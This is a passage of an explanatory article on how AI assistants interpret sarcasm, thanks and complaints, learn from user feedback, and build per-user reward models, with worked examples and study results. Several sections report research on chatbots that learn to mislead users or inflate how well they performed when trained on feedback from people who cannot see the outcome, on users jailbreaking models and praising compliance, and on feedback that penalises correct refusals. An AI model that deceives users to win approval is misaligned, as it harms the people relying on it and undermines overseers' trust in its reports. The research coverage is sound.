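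People also find these types hard to separate, and agreed on only 39 percent of brooding lines. An assistant rarely needs to know the type, since brooding and deadpan complaints both mean that something went wrong. Self-deprecating sarcasm is an exception. If the woman writes "I'm a genius, I only burned it twice", she is criticising her own cooking and not necessarily the recipe.

The models also mistook teasing for sarcasm. When a character jokingly called a friend a big liar, every model labelled the line obnoxious sarcasm, but the annotators considered it playful and not sarcastic.

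Newer models do much better, at least on scripted dialogue. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions about what speakers meant. For ironic remarks in English dialogue from a television comedy, the results were as follows:

| Reader | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85% |
| Ten native speakers | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% |
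| Llama-3.3-70B | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% |

With only about 20 such questions, Gemini's lead over the native speakers could be due to chance, but the gap between the best and weakest models is too large to explain that way. Small models, which developers may use to save money or to keep messages on the user's phone, may be much worse at recognising irony.

When models misread irony, they usually took the remark literally. In Chinese dialogue, literal readings made up 76 percent of their errors, compared with 15 percent of native speakers' errors. Across the benchmark, prompting models to consider the speaker's thoughts and intentions reduced the share of errors that were literal readings, but some of the errors that replaced them were wrong non-literal readings.

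Online comments are harder for models. *You Really Didn't Get That?* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents 4,735 five-option questions about indirect and playful comments on Chinese social media. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 68.7 percent, while people scored 90.8 percent on a sample of the questions. Models often recognised that a comment was ironic but misjudged its target or strength. For example, under an advertisement for emigrating on a religious visa, one user joked that Buddha now carries only the wealthy across. GPT interpreted this as stronger moral criticism than the annotators did. They saw mostly amused disbelief.

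These scores probably understate how well the models would understand a typical user. The researchers chose comments that were easy to misread, and models wrote the first drafts of the questions. GPT-5.5 answered 97 percent of its own questions correctly but only 63 percent of those by other models, so the scores depended on the wording of the questions as well as on the comments. Still, a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee good learning from feedback. In an experiment described in the next section, a model that labelled users' reactions misread sarcastic ones.

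### What an assistant can do about a doubtful remark

The easiest way to interpret a sarcastic remark is to read it with the conversation before it. When Hong and colleagues removed the context, models' average accuracy fell from 68.7 to 29.6 percent, not far above the 20 percent they would get by guessing. A recipe assistant should also check its own log, where it would find that it had already suggested lentils twice that week. But it has to store that history, which some users won't want, and several past sarcastic complaints may lead it to doubt sincere praise.

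The assistant can also watch whether the user keeps the result or asks for another. Suppose the mostly sincere user asks for a replacement after 60 percent of bad results and 5 percent of good ones, whether or not they said "wonderful". After a "wonderful", the chance that the result was bad rises from 18 to 73 percent if they ask for a replacement, and falls to about 9 percent if they keep it. This requires no extra effort from the user, but the evidence may come late, and the user may have reasons unrelated to quality. Someone may replace a good recipe because the shop had no leeks, or cook a poor one because it is late and everyone is hungry.

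A plain follow-up question, such as "Would you like fewer lentil dishes?", gets a more direct answer and gives the assistant an example from which to learn the user's habits. It also interrupts her, so the assistant should ask only when the answer is worth the annoyance. Suppose the penalty is 5 for mistaking a bad result for a good one, 1 for mistaking a good result for a bad one, and 0.5 for asking. If the chance of a bad result is 18 percent, the average penalty is 0.18 × 5 = 0.9 for accepting the praise and 0.82 × 1 = 0.82 for treating it as a complaint, so the assistant should ask. If the chance is 3 percent, the average penalty for accepting the praise is only 0.15, so the assistant should let the remark pass.

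Ignoring a sarcastic remark avoids learning the opposite of what the user meant, but it can distort the record. Suppose the woman comments on ten dinners, sincerely praising six and complaining about four, three of them sarcastically. If the assistant discards everything that sounds sarcastic, it keeps six compliments and one complaint, and her apparent approval rises from 60 to 86 percent. The assistant would do better to mark such remarks as unresolved and ask her about a few chosen at random, to find out how many were complaints.

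## Learning from thanks, complaints and silence

Users rarely rate an assistant's answers, but many send a follow-up message, and developers can train the assistant on it. Suppose the woman with the recipe assistant asks for a lentil soup, gets a recipe that takes two hours, and replies, "I meant something quick." Turning her reply into training data takes four steps.

1. Detect the feedback. Her reply is about the recipe, whereas a request for a cake would reveal little about the soup.
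2. Assign a direction. This is a complaint, so the recipe counts as a bad answer.
3. Extract the content. She wanted a soup she could make quickly.
4. Update the model. Training makes the two-hour recipe less likely in future, or a quicker one more likely.

The method that Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) describe in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* does all this in one calculation. It compares the probability the model gave each word of its reply with the probability it gives the same word after seeing the user's next message:

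score of a word = log(probability with the message / probability without it).

If the probability of "two" in "two hours" drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the score is ln(0.2), or −1.6, and training makes the word less likely. If she had asked for a cake instead, the probabilities would hardly have changed and the model would have learned almost nothing. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model's answers beat the original's more than 85 percent of the time after 50 interactions. But the calculation doesn't check whether the user's message is fair, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could exploit it to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

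### How often users react

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two large collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their conversations, and LMSYS comes from a website where people compare language models. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in about a hundred conversations. From the fifth message onwards, 85 of 86 messages in WildChat and 24 of 25 in LMSYS contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare.

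These figures depend on a broad definition, which counts rephrasing a request or asking for missing details as negative feedback. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, used a narrower one and found that 17 percent of WildChat follow-ups were negative, 1 percent positive and 82 percent neither. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, got a figure in between. About 36 percent of follow-ups in their study asked the model to try again and explained what to change. Among follow-ups after the fifth message, the share was 83 percent. Long conversations may contain more complaints because satisfied users have already left.

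Automatic feedback detection can be unreliable. When Liu and colleagues gave whole conversations to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, only 26 percent of the messages it labelled as praise were praise. Peng and colleagues used a larger model on single follow-ups and found that most of its positive and negative labels were correct.

Silence is even harder to interpret. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used a language model to look for failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The model found failures in 63 percent of the conversations, and in 79 percent of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. By these figures, 57 percent of the conversations without a complaint still contained a failure, compared with 63 percent of all conversations, so the absence of a complaint was barely any evidence of success.

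The 79 percent is partly a result of how people used the service. In 63 percent of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no later message in which to complain. In longer conversations, 50 percent of failures had no visible sign. Potts and Sudhof also gave some of the same requests to newer models. These failed much less often, but most of the newer models' failures would still have passed without a complaint.

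### Praise for bad answers and complaints about good ones

A system can detect praise correctly and still learn the wrong thing from it. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Some came from users who praised the model for complying when they tried to jailbreak it, or get it to do something its developers had trained it to refuse. Requests that led to praise were vaguer than average in LMSYS but slightly better than average in WildChat, so much of the praise in WildChat may have been deserved.

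Complaints can be wrong too. When a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, the user may object, and a reward model trained on that objection learns to penalise refusals. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such cases among about 186,000 training examples. Changing these few labels had large effects, both good and bad. In tests on dangerous requests, the smaller of their two reward models preferred a refusal 90 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent without the correction. On harmless requests, it preferred a helpful answer 72 percent of the time, down from 97 percent.

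Milder versions of this will occur with a recipe assistant. If the woman complains that it won't approve of pink chicken, her complaint shows how she likes her chicken, but the assistant's answer was still right.

### Using the content of a complaint

What a complaint says seems more useful than the fact that it is negative, because it describes what a better answer would look like. Liu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each answer that had drawn a complaint. It wrote one from the original request alone and the other after reading the failed answer and the complaint. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on one set or the other. The table gives their scores on MT-Bench, which has short questions written by researchers, and WildBench, which has longer, harder questions from real users. Higher scores are better, but the two benchmarks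 use different scales.

| Source of complaints, model trained | Short questions: request only | Short questions: with complaint | Harder questions: request only | Harder questions: with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

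Using the complaint helped on short questions in three of the four cases and hurt on harder questions in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state clearly what they want in the harder questions. Training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which may make it follow clear instructions less closely.

The guess may be less harmful with a single user. Suppose someone asks for a soup and then complains about the onions. Learning to leave onions out of everybody's soup would make a model worse, but leaving them out of hers might make a personal assistant better. Jin and colleagues moved in this direction by combining rewritten answers with a summary of each user's past preferences. In a study with ten people, the trained model's answers beat the original model's 73 percent of the time. The method gained 23 points on a test of how well answers suited particular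 users, but only 2.5 points without a filter that removed poor examples, including rewrites that a reward model scored below the original answer.

### Retraining a small model every night

Most of these experiments trained a model on a fixed set of conversations. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested a model that learned from its own work every night. Each day, a small language model attempted 30 tasks and a simulated user reacted to each result. A judge then chose which attempts the model should learn from, and that night the model trained on those lessons and some from the recent past. The experiment had 127 runs, the longest lasting a year.

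Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the model had to find and buy a product that matched a request. An exam on 50 other requests scored its progress from 0 to 100. When the judge had access to the true outcome of each attempt, the average score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, the score reached 55 after a week but fell to 27 after two. Showing it the user's words as well didn't help. In five such runs that each lasted a year, the average peaked at 52 and ended at 5.

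The judge may not explain the whole difference, because the self-judging models also retried failed tasks and trained on the results, while the models with the true outcome did not. The task was also narrow. Before training, the model bought something on 19 percent of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of lessons chosen by true outcome, it bought something on 99 percent, but the products matched the requests no better than before. It had mostly learned to complete a purchase, and in the runs that later collapsed, it had stopped buying. Someone's taste in food is much more complicated, so an assistant might learn and forget it at quite different speeds from those seen here.

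### Three versions of a reaction reader

As an alternative to having the shopping model judge itself, Kongsilp used a separate model that read the user's request and reaction but never saw the result. This judge did not change during a run, so the shopping model's decline could not affect it. It could approve an attempt, reject it or abstain. The shopping model learned from approved attempts and from successful retries of rejected ones.

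The first version learned from the satisfaction labels that Peng and colleagues produced for WildChat. It worked fairly well with a simulated user who reacted plainly and said "perfect" only when the purchase was fully correct. Four of five runs scored between 34 and 59 after two weeks, although none had learned from more than seven attempts.

The second version learned from labels by a larger language model, Qwen3-32B. Kongsilp tested it with a more lifelike simulated user, who sometimes thanked the model for a failed attempt and left. Two of the five runs reached 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. Each of those three had learned from one to three conversations in which the user politely gave up and Qwen3-32B mistook this for success. In one case, the user asked for loafers, the model bought nothing, and the user wrote, "That's perfectly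 fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" Qwen3-32B gave this the top score with 92 percent confidence.

This is a false accept, in which the system treats a reaction to a failure as approval and learns from it. To prevent this, the third version first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict, meaning one that states whether the result was good or bad, rather than thanks, a joke or silence. It scores the reaction only if it is at least 80 percent confident that the verdict is clear, and it abstains if it is less than 70 percent confident in the score. The table shows how the three versions treat typical reactions, based on the first version's actual readings and the labelling guides for the other two.

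| Reaction | Version one | Version two | Version three |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Perfect, exactly what I needed" | Approval | Approval | Approval |
| "Ok, that works" | Approval | Approval, at half weight | Approval, at half weight |
| Thanks for trying, then leaving | Approval | Often approval | Abstains |
| "I guess that'll do" | Approval | Abstains | Abstains |
| "I said size 9" | Rejection | Rejection | Rejection |

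Kongsilp had the second and third versions read the same recorded reactions. The second mistook 15.8 percent of give-ups and polite complaints for success (93 of 589), and the third mistook 1.0 percent (6 of 589). But the third version also recognised fewer plain acceptances as approval, 59 percent compared with 70 percent for the second. The comparison is also biased in favour of the third version, because its labelling guide included an example almost identical to the loafers message and the recorded reactions came from the same simulated user.

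Four of five new runs with the third version scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 that models reached with the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on its first night.

The labels contained many errors. Qwen3-32B had also written some difficult reactions for training, and when it labelled them under the third version's guide, it marked as approval about half of the sarcastic ones, half of the politely unhappy ones, and a quarter of those in which a user reluctantly settled for the result. Kongsilp concludes that using a bigger model to read the reactions would not by itself solve the problem. That may be too pessimistic, at least about sarcasm, because in the earlier test on television dialogue, the best model understood far more of the ironic remarks than Qwen3-32B did.

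### False accepts against scarce lessons

A rough calculation shows why the second version did so much damage. An untrained shopping model buys nothing on about 24 of its 30 daily tasks, and the lifelike user gives up after about half of those failures, or about 12 times on the first day. If the reader mistakes 15.8 percent of these give-ups for success, the model learns from about two failures that night. At 1.0 percent, it would learn from a failure about once in eight nights. The second version had met its target of misreading at most 3 percent of negative reactions overall, but it misread give-ups, the kind an untrained model provokes most, far more often.

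The first night matters because the model has so few other lessons. In the 20 two-week runs that Kongsilp compares, six of the seven that learned from a failed attempt on the first night collapsed, and none of the other 13 did. Over the first two weeks of 97 WebShop runs with all kinds of judges, runs with a higher share of failures among their lessons also tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, because a model that has stopped buying can only produce failures. The first-night comparison is better evidence because the models all started at about the same level.

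In general, if a share p of attempts succeed and the reader accepts a share t of the successes and a share f of the failures, then

share of failures among the lessons = (1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + p·t].

The next table applies this formula to two invented readers and an assistant that attempts 30 tasks a day.

| | Lenient reader | Strict reader |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted (t) | 40% | 20% |
| Failures accepted (f) | 5% | 0.5% |
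| Lessons a day when 3 of 30 attempts succeed | 2.6, of which 53% are failures | 0.7, of which 18% are failures |
| Lessons a day when 24 of 30 attempts succeed | 9.9, of which 3% are failures | 4.8, of which 0.6% are failures |

The lenient reader is dangerous until the assistant performs well, and fairly safe after that. A developer could therefore start with a strict reader and relax it once an independent check shows that the assistant is succeeding.

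A reader that is too strict may also cause harm. Kongsilp continued the runs with the third version for 60 days, and the four that had done well declined steadily, from 53–60 on day 14 to 9–22 on day 60. They learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 for models given the true outcome, and the reader had let through only 10 to 13 percent of their good attempts.

Nobody knows whether the shortage of lessons caused the decline. Runs with the first version had even fewer lessons and kept their gains, but they lasted only two weeks. False accepts may also have contributed. Failures made up 2 to 10 percent of the lessons, or roughly 2 to 12 failures over 60 days at two lessons a day, and a single one had ruined the fifth run. Kongsilp suggests limiting a model with the true outcome to two lessons a day. If it also declined, scarcity would be the likely cause.

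An assistant can also learn from what people do, which gives it more lessons without making its reader less strict. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 people as they read a language model's answers. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55 to 64 percent. Few people would want a webcam tracking their eyes while they read recipes, but the woman's assistant could note which recipes she saves or cooks again.

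### When the user cannot see the result

Even a perfect reader of feedback can only work out what the user believes, and the user may be wrong. Kongsilp tested this with τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a model changes bookings and orders in a database. Another language model played the customer, who could see the conversation but not the database. Customers often thanked the model sincerely after it used the wrong payment method or missed a detail. The third version of the reader interpreted their thanks correctly, yet 80 percent of the attempts it approved were failures.

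Thanks therefore carried very little information about success. Models that learned from true outcomes succeeded in about 17 percent of conversations, so choosing lessons at random would have produced almost as many successes as choosing those the customer approved. In an earlier check on airline tasks, the reader found approval after 30 percent of failures but only 6 percent of successes. One reason may be that some airline tasks require the model to refuse what the customer wants.

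After 30 days of learning from customers, the larger model in this experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 4 percent of exam tasks, down from 23 percent. The same model fell from 23 to 13 percent when it learned only from true successes, so hidden outcomes can't explain the whole drop. About three-quarters of those successes were airline tasks, and the model got worse at the other kinds. With three runs of each type, the difference between 4 and 13 percent could be chance. The damage is clearer on airline tasks, where the models that learned from customers ended at 2 percent and those that learned from true successes ended at 35 percent.

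Kongsilp's experiments used only simulated users, and real people may be more or less polite and may notice different things. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people from four countries on an earlier version of this benchmark. Simulation understated the models' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. A direct test of Kongsilp's result would keep the same model and tasks but replace the simulated customers with people, as *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) did for 165 tasks. Kongsilp's models were also tiny by current standards, and a larger one might evaluate its own work more accurately or recover from a bad lesson more easily.

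An experiment with 200 people supports the point about hidden outcomes. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues asked participants to shop for a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and to ask a chatbot about its features. Some used a chatbot trained on ratings given straight after a conversation, and others used one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Language models supplied both sets of ratings. Participants rated their satisfaction out of 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

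| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first set of ratings could not distinguish the two chatbots, although one often misled its users. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain how this can happen in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They prove that, under certain conditions, training on feedback from people who see only part of what happened will produce a system that makes its performance look better than it is, goes to excessive lengths to impress them, or both. Even if developers know exactly what these people can't see, the feedback sometimes fits several accounts of what the people want.

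For recipes, the assistant can often solve this by asking after dinner, but some faults stay hidden even then. If the woman asks for a low-salt stew and the recipe contains twice the salt she wanted, she may love it and say so. The assistant can learn from her praise that she likes the flavour, but it has to check the salt by adding up the amounts in the ingredients.

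## Reward models fitted to one user

Even an assistant that reads every reaction correctly has only a handful of judgments about dishes the woman has already seen. To choose tonight's dinner, it has to predict what she will think of other dishes. A per-user reward model makes this prediction by giving each dish a score that depends on the user.

### Two users who want opposite things

A pooled reward model gives each item the same score for everybody. Suppose 70 percent of an app's users would pick a hot curry over a mild one 88 percent of the time, which is a Bradley-Terry advantage of 2. The other 30 percent prefer the mild curry just as strongly. Overall, people pick the hot curry 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 65 percent of the time, so a pooled model gives it an advantage of about 0.6 and recommends it to everyone. This recommendation matches the majority's choice 88 percent of the time and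 the minority's only 12 percent of the time, which is worse than picking a curry at random.

Pooling also has an advantage, because ratings from thousands of users can teach a model that burnt garlic ruins a sauce, which three ratings from one woman probably can't. Most personal reward models therefore use everyone's ratings to learn how dishes differ, and learn only a little about each user.

### Shared features and personal weights

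A factored reward model calculates a user's score for an item as

r_u(x) = w_u · f(x).

Here f(x) is a short list of numbers that describe the item, and w_u lists how much user u cares about each one. A neural network learns the features from all users' choices, and only the weights differ between users. Learned features have no names, but suppose there are two, quickness and heat. Across other users, the average weights are 1 for quickness and 0.5 for heat, and individual weights typically differ from these by τ = 0.5. One update for a new user might go like this.

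1. The assistant offers the woman a hot curry (quickness 1, heat 2) and a mild risotto (0 for both). With average weights, the curry scores 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and the risotto scores 0, so the model gives her a 12 percent chance of picking the risotto.
2. She picks the risotto. The features of the chosen dish minus those of the rejected one are d = (−1, −2).
3. The best new weights satisfy w = w₀ + τ² × (1 − p) × d, where w₀ is the average and p is the probability that the new weights give to her choice. Trying different values of p until both sides agree gives p = 0.26.
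4. The weight for quickness becomes 1 − 0.25 × 0.74 × 1 = 0.81, and the weight for heat becomes 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.74 × 2 = 0.13.

The model's estimate of how much she likes chilli has fallen, but it still predicts that she will probably choose the curry next time. The shrinkage comes from the average weights, which act as a prior, an assumption about her taste before she has made any choices. If users varied more, with τ = 1, the same choice would move her weight for heat to −0.39, and the model would infer from one dinner that she dislikes chilli.

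A single choice also can't show which feature mattered. The update changed the weight for heat more because the dishes differed more in heat, but she may have chosen the risotto because she had time to stir it that evening.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

After one comparison, many weights remain plausible. Lee and colleagues represent this uncertainty by modelling each user as a bell-shaped distribution over possible tastes. A network turns each comparison into a distribution with a centre and a variance. The method then averages the centres, giving more influence to those with smaller variances. It compares this average with 8 or 12 preference styles that all users share and gives the closest styles the largest weights.

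The combined variance falls with every comparison, whether or not the comparisons agree. Suppose +1 represents a preference for formal answers and −1 a preference for casual ones, and two comparisons each have a variance of 1. If both are centred on +1, the combined estimate is centred on +1 with a variance of 0.5. If one is centred on +1 and the other on −1, the combined estimate is centred on 0, but its variance is still 0.5. The network can partly compensate by giving ambiguous comparisons larger variances.

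Uncertainty also enters the prediction. If a user's weights are spread over several styles, the model calculates the average lead μ that those styles give one response, and the variance s² of their leads around that average. The probability that the user picks that response is

sigmoid(μ / √(1 + πs²/8)).

Suppose a user's weight is split equally between two styles, one of which gives a recipe a lead of 3 and the other a lead of −1. The average lead is 1 and the variance is 4, so the probability that the user prefers the recipe is 0.65, instead of the 0.73 that a lead of 1 would give with no variance.

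In PRISM, the method predicted 61.6 percent of new users' choices from an average of 9.6 comparisons each, while a pooled model predicted 60.2 percent. The method's predicted probabilities improved more than its accuracy. Across all users, the typical gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency fell from 8.4 percentage points to 2.7. More reliable probabilities would help an assistant decide when to ask instead of guessing.

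### Embeddings and learned starting points

Keeping a distribution for each user goes back to variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024. Their method compresses a user's past comparisons into an embedding, a list of numbers that a shared network takes as input along with the response. An embedding is more flexible than a set of weights because it can affect the network's score for a response in complicated ways. But Lee and colleagues note that with little feedback, the embedding can stop carrying information about the user. In their PRISM test, the method predicted 58.8 percent of new users' choices, fewer than the pooled model did.

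Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, instead use meta-learning to find a starting point that works best after a small adjustment for each user. Their model has two scoring functions shared by all users, and each user has their own weight for each function. During training, the model adjusts a user's weights in one small step using a tenth of that user's comparisons, then measures its errors on the rest. It changes the shared functions and the starting weights to reduce those errors.

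On new PRISM users, this model scored 64.9 percent and the pooled model, which used the same underlying features, scored 64.2 percent. When the researchers trained each user's weights without the learned starting point, accuracy fell to 63.1 percent, so with this little data, personal weights can be less accurate than pooled ones.

It is also unclear how personal the adapted model is. With Adam, the training algorithm the researchers used, one step at their PRISM learning rate moves each weight by only about 0.001. Unless the scoring functions produce very large numbers, every user's model probably stays close to the shared one. Researchers could test this simply by predicting each person's choices with someone else's weights. If accuracy hardly fell, the weights would contain little information about the person.

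### Profiles in words

A personal model can also describe its user in words. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a profile of the user from a sample of their past choices. The model turns the profile into weighted criteria and scores each response against them. Because it writes a new profile for each request, it can represent someone who wants short answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation.

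The researchers trained the model in three stages. They first trained it to imitate a stronger model's evaluations. They then rewarded it for picking the response the user had picked and for covering the preferences the user had stated. Finally, they trained it on increasingly difficult cases.

The system can write several profiles for the same user and average the scores, which reduces the effect of one bad profile. It also sorts profiles into 50 groups, called prototypes, and adds scores based on similar users. On PRISM, accuracy was 65.3 percent with one profile and 68.1 percent with 16 profiles and 8 similar users. Using 16 similar users instead of 8 lowered accuracy from 68.1 to 64.6 percent. With 8 similar users and no profile of the user, accuracy was 57.7 percent, compared with 63.3 percent for a pooled model.

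Asking people what they want may work about as well as inferring it. In a preliminary test on part of PRISM, OpenAI's o3 picked the response the user preferred 62.4 percent of the time with no information about the user, 64.0 percent after inferring a profile, and 64.2 percent when given the user's statement of how an AI should answer. Combining these with the importance users gave to qualities such as factuality raised accuracy to 66.2 percent.

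### Reversing a user's past choices

The simplest way to personalise a language model is to put the user's past comparisons in its prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether models used this information properly. When a model had predicted a user's choice correctly, they swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the user's history, so that it fitted someone who would make the opposite choice. The models kept their original prediction 86 percent of the time.

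The models made some use of the history. On a dataset with two types of simulated user, one model's accuracy in training was 97 percent with the history and 48 percent without it. On new questions, it scored only 53 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked before, instead of on what the user had preferred. The models had only about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

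The researchers' alternative is test-time training, which changes some of the model's internal weights for each user just before it makes a prediction. For each past comparison, the change is

new weights = old weights + η × v × (k₊ − k₋)ᵀ.

Here k₊ and k₋ are the model's internal summaries of the chosen and rejected responses, v points in the direction of higher reward, and η sets the step size. This update resembles the one for the curry and the risotto but lacks the factor (1 − p), so a choice the model predicted with high probability changes the weights as much as an unlikely one.

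After the same reversal of labels, these models changed their prediction 78 percent of the time. That is an improvement, but it makes accurate labels more important, because if the assistant mistakes the woman's sarcastic "wonderful" for praise, the update moves the model just as far in the wrong direction.

### Learning from responses nobody rated

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) supplements a user's few comparisons with a large pool of responses she has not rated. The model predicts which of these she would like and trains on its high-confidence predictions.

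Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so a model could give two soups scores of 101 and 100 and two cakes scores of 1 and 0. It would rank each pair correctly, but the soup the user rejected would outscore the cake she chose. Xu and colleagues therefore penalise the model when a pair's average score is far from zero, which moves both pairs towards 0.5 and −0.5. They then fit a curve for each user that converts a response's score into the probability that the user would choose it. They use responses with a high probability as positive examples and those with a low probability as negative ones, and leave the rest out of training.

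On summaries of Reddit posts, adding unrated responses raised accuracy by 1.2 points for users in the training data and by 0.4 for new users. Without the penalty, adding them lowered accuracy by 5.8 points for users in the training data. But the penalty also hides real differences. If the woman loves every soup and hates every cake, the model still gives both pairs an average near zero. A positive label therefore means only that a response is better than the usual answer to the same request, and she may still dislike it.

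### Gains with real and simulated users

The table compares each personal model with the pooled model in the same paper. It gives results for new users where the researchers reported them separately. The Reddit, Chatbot Arena and PRISM data contain choices by real people, while PersonalLLM, HelpSteer2 and UF-P-2 use simulated users.

| Method and source | Dataset | Users | Comparisons per new user | Pooled | Personal | Gain (points) |
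|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, tested by Lee and colleagues | PRISM | Real | 9.6 | 60.2% | 58.8% | −1.4 |
| Weights with uncertainty, Lee and colleagues | PRISM | Real | 9.6 | 60.2% | 61.6% | 1.4 |
| Same | Reddit summaries | Real | 50 | 60.4% | 62.4% | 2.0 |
| Same | PersonalLLM | Simulated | 9 | 90.5% | 95.1% | 4.6 |
| Learned starting point, Cai and colleagues | PRISM | Real | About 3 conversations | 64.2% | 64.9% | 0.7 |
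| Same | Reddit summaries | Real | 50 | 67.8% | 69.0% | 1.2 |
| One written profile, Zhang and colleagues | PRISM | Real | Sample of past choices | 63.3% | 65.3% | 2.0 |
| Same | Chatbot Arena | Real | Sample of past choices | 67.2% | 72.7% | 5.5 |
| Unrated responses, Xu and colleagues | Reddit summaries | Real | 50 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| Same | Chatbot Arena | Real | 12 | 78.1% | 81.0% | 2.9 |
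| Same | HelpSteer2 | Simulated | 10 | 63.2% | 71.2% | 8.0 |
| Test-time training, Wang and colleagues | PersonalLLM | Simulated | 4 | 48.8% | 61.3% | 12.4 |
| Same | UF-P-2 | Simulated | 4 | 49.9% | 75.4% | 25.5 |

Gains with real people are mostly small, and the two largest have caveats. Xu and colleagues' pooled model scored slightly below the ready-made reward model that supplied its features, and well below the 67.8 percent that Cai and colleagues' pooled model reached on Reddit summaries. Much of Xu and colleagues' 5.8-point gain may therefore come from a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues used a version of Chatbot Arena that earlier researchers had filtered to keep users who suit personalisation. Their model also writes out reasoning before it scores, which the pooled model doesn't do. A fairer baseline would also write out reasoning, but without information about the user.

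Simulated users suit these methods unusually well. Each PersonalLLM user is a fixed set of weights on the scores of ten existing reward models, which is the structure that a factored model assumes. Mood, flattery and changes of mind therefore don't affect the feedback. Success with these users shows that a method can recover stable weights when they exist.

The way researchers choose response pairs also affects the scores. Lee and colleagues paired the best and worst of eight responses for each PersonalLLM user, and people with different tastes often agree on which of those two is better. Their pooled model scored 90.5 percent, while Wang and colleagues' pooled model did no better than chance on their own version of PersonalLLM. Readers therefore can't rank the methods by comparing percentages from different papers.

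A score near 62 percent also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is poor, because people's choices can be inconsistent. Suppose people facing the same pair twice would repeat their choice 70 percent of the time. Someone who picks her favourite with probability p repeats a choice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.70 when p is about 0.82. If every pair were like this, no model could predict more than about 82 percent of the choices, even one fitted perfectly to the user.

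### A benchmark without the user

Standard datasets mix personal taste with general quality. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tried to separate them using 2,830 questions, each from a different person with known requirements. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the requirements and one that avoided them. Human annotators scored how well the answers met the requirements, giving the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. Scores for factuality, relevance and helpfulness were closer, though the second kind still scored up to 0.7 points lower.

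None of the models tested scored above 76 percent in any of the three subject areas. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 72.4 percent on arts and entertainment, 75.9 on lifestyle and 75.5 on society. It had also written the answers, which may have helped. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 65 and 74 percent.

The main test gave the models no information about the user, so these figures don't measure how well they can adapt to a person. Scores above 50 percent show that personal requirements overlap with what most people want. When Ma and colleagues added each user's earlier questions to the prompt, accuracy fell. It recovered, and often exceeded the original level, when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely requirements. When the models were given the true requirements, accuracy was nearly perfect. This suggests that working out what a person wants is harder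 for them than checking whether an answer provides it.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether benchmark scores predict how well a reward model improves another model's answers. When they used the reward models in training, the rank correlation was 0.37 for their benchmark, 0.14 for PRISM and 0.03 for Chatbot Arena. But they compared only six reward models, so a correlation of 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

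### When differences between users help

A factored model needs users who differ from one another. Suppose everyone who likes salty food likes hot food to the same degree. Their choices then depend only on a dish's combined salt and heat, so the model can't learn a separate feature for each. If a newcomer loves salt and hates chilli, no set of personal weights will describe her preferences.

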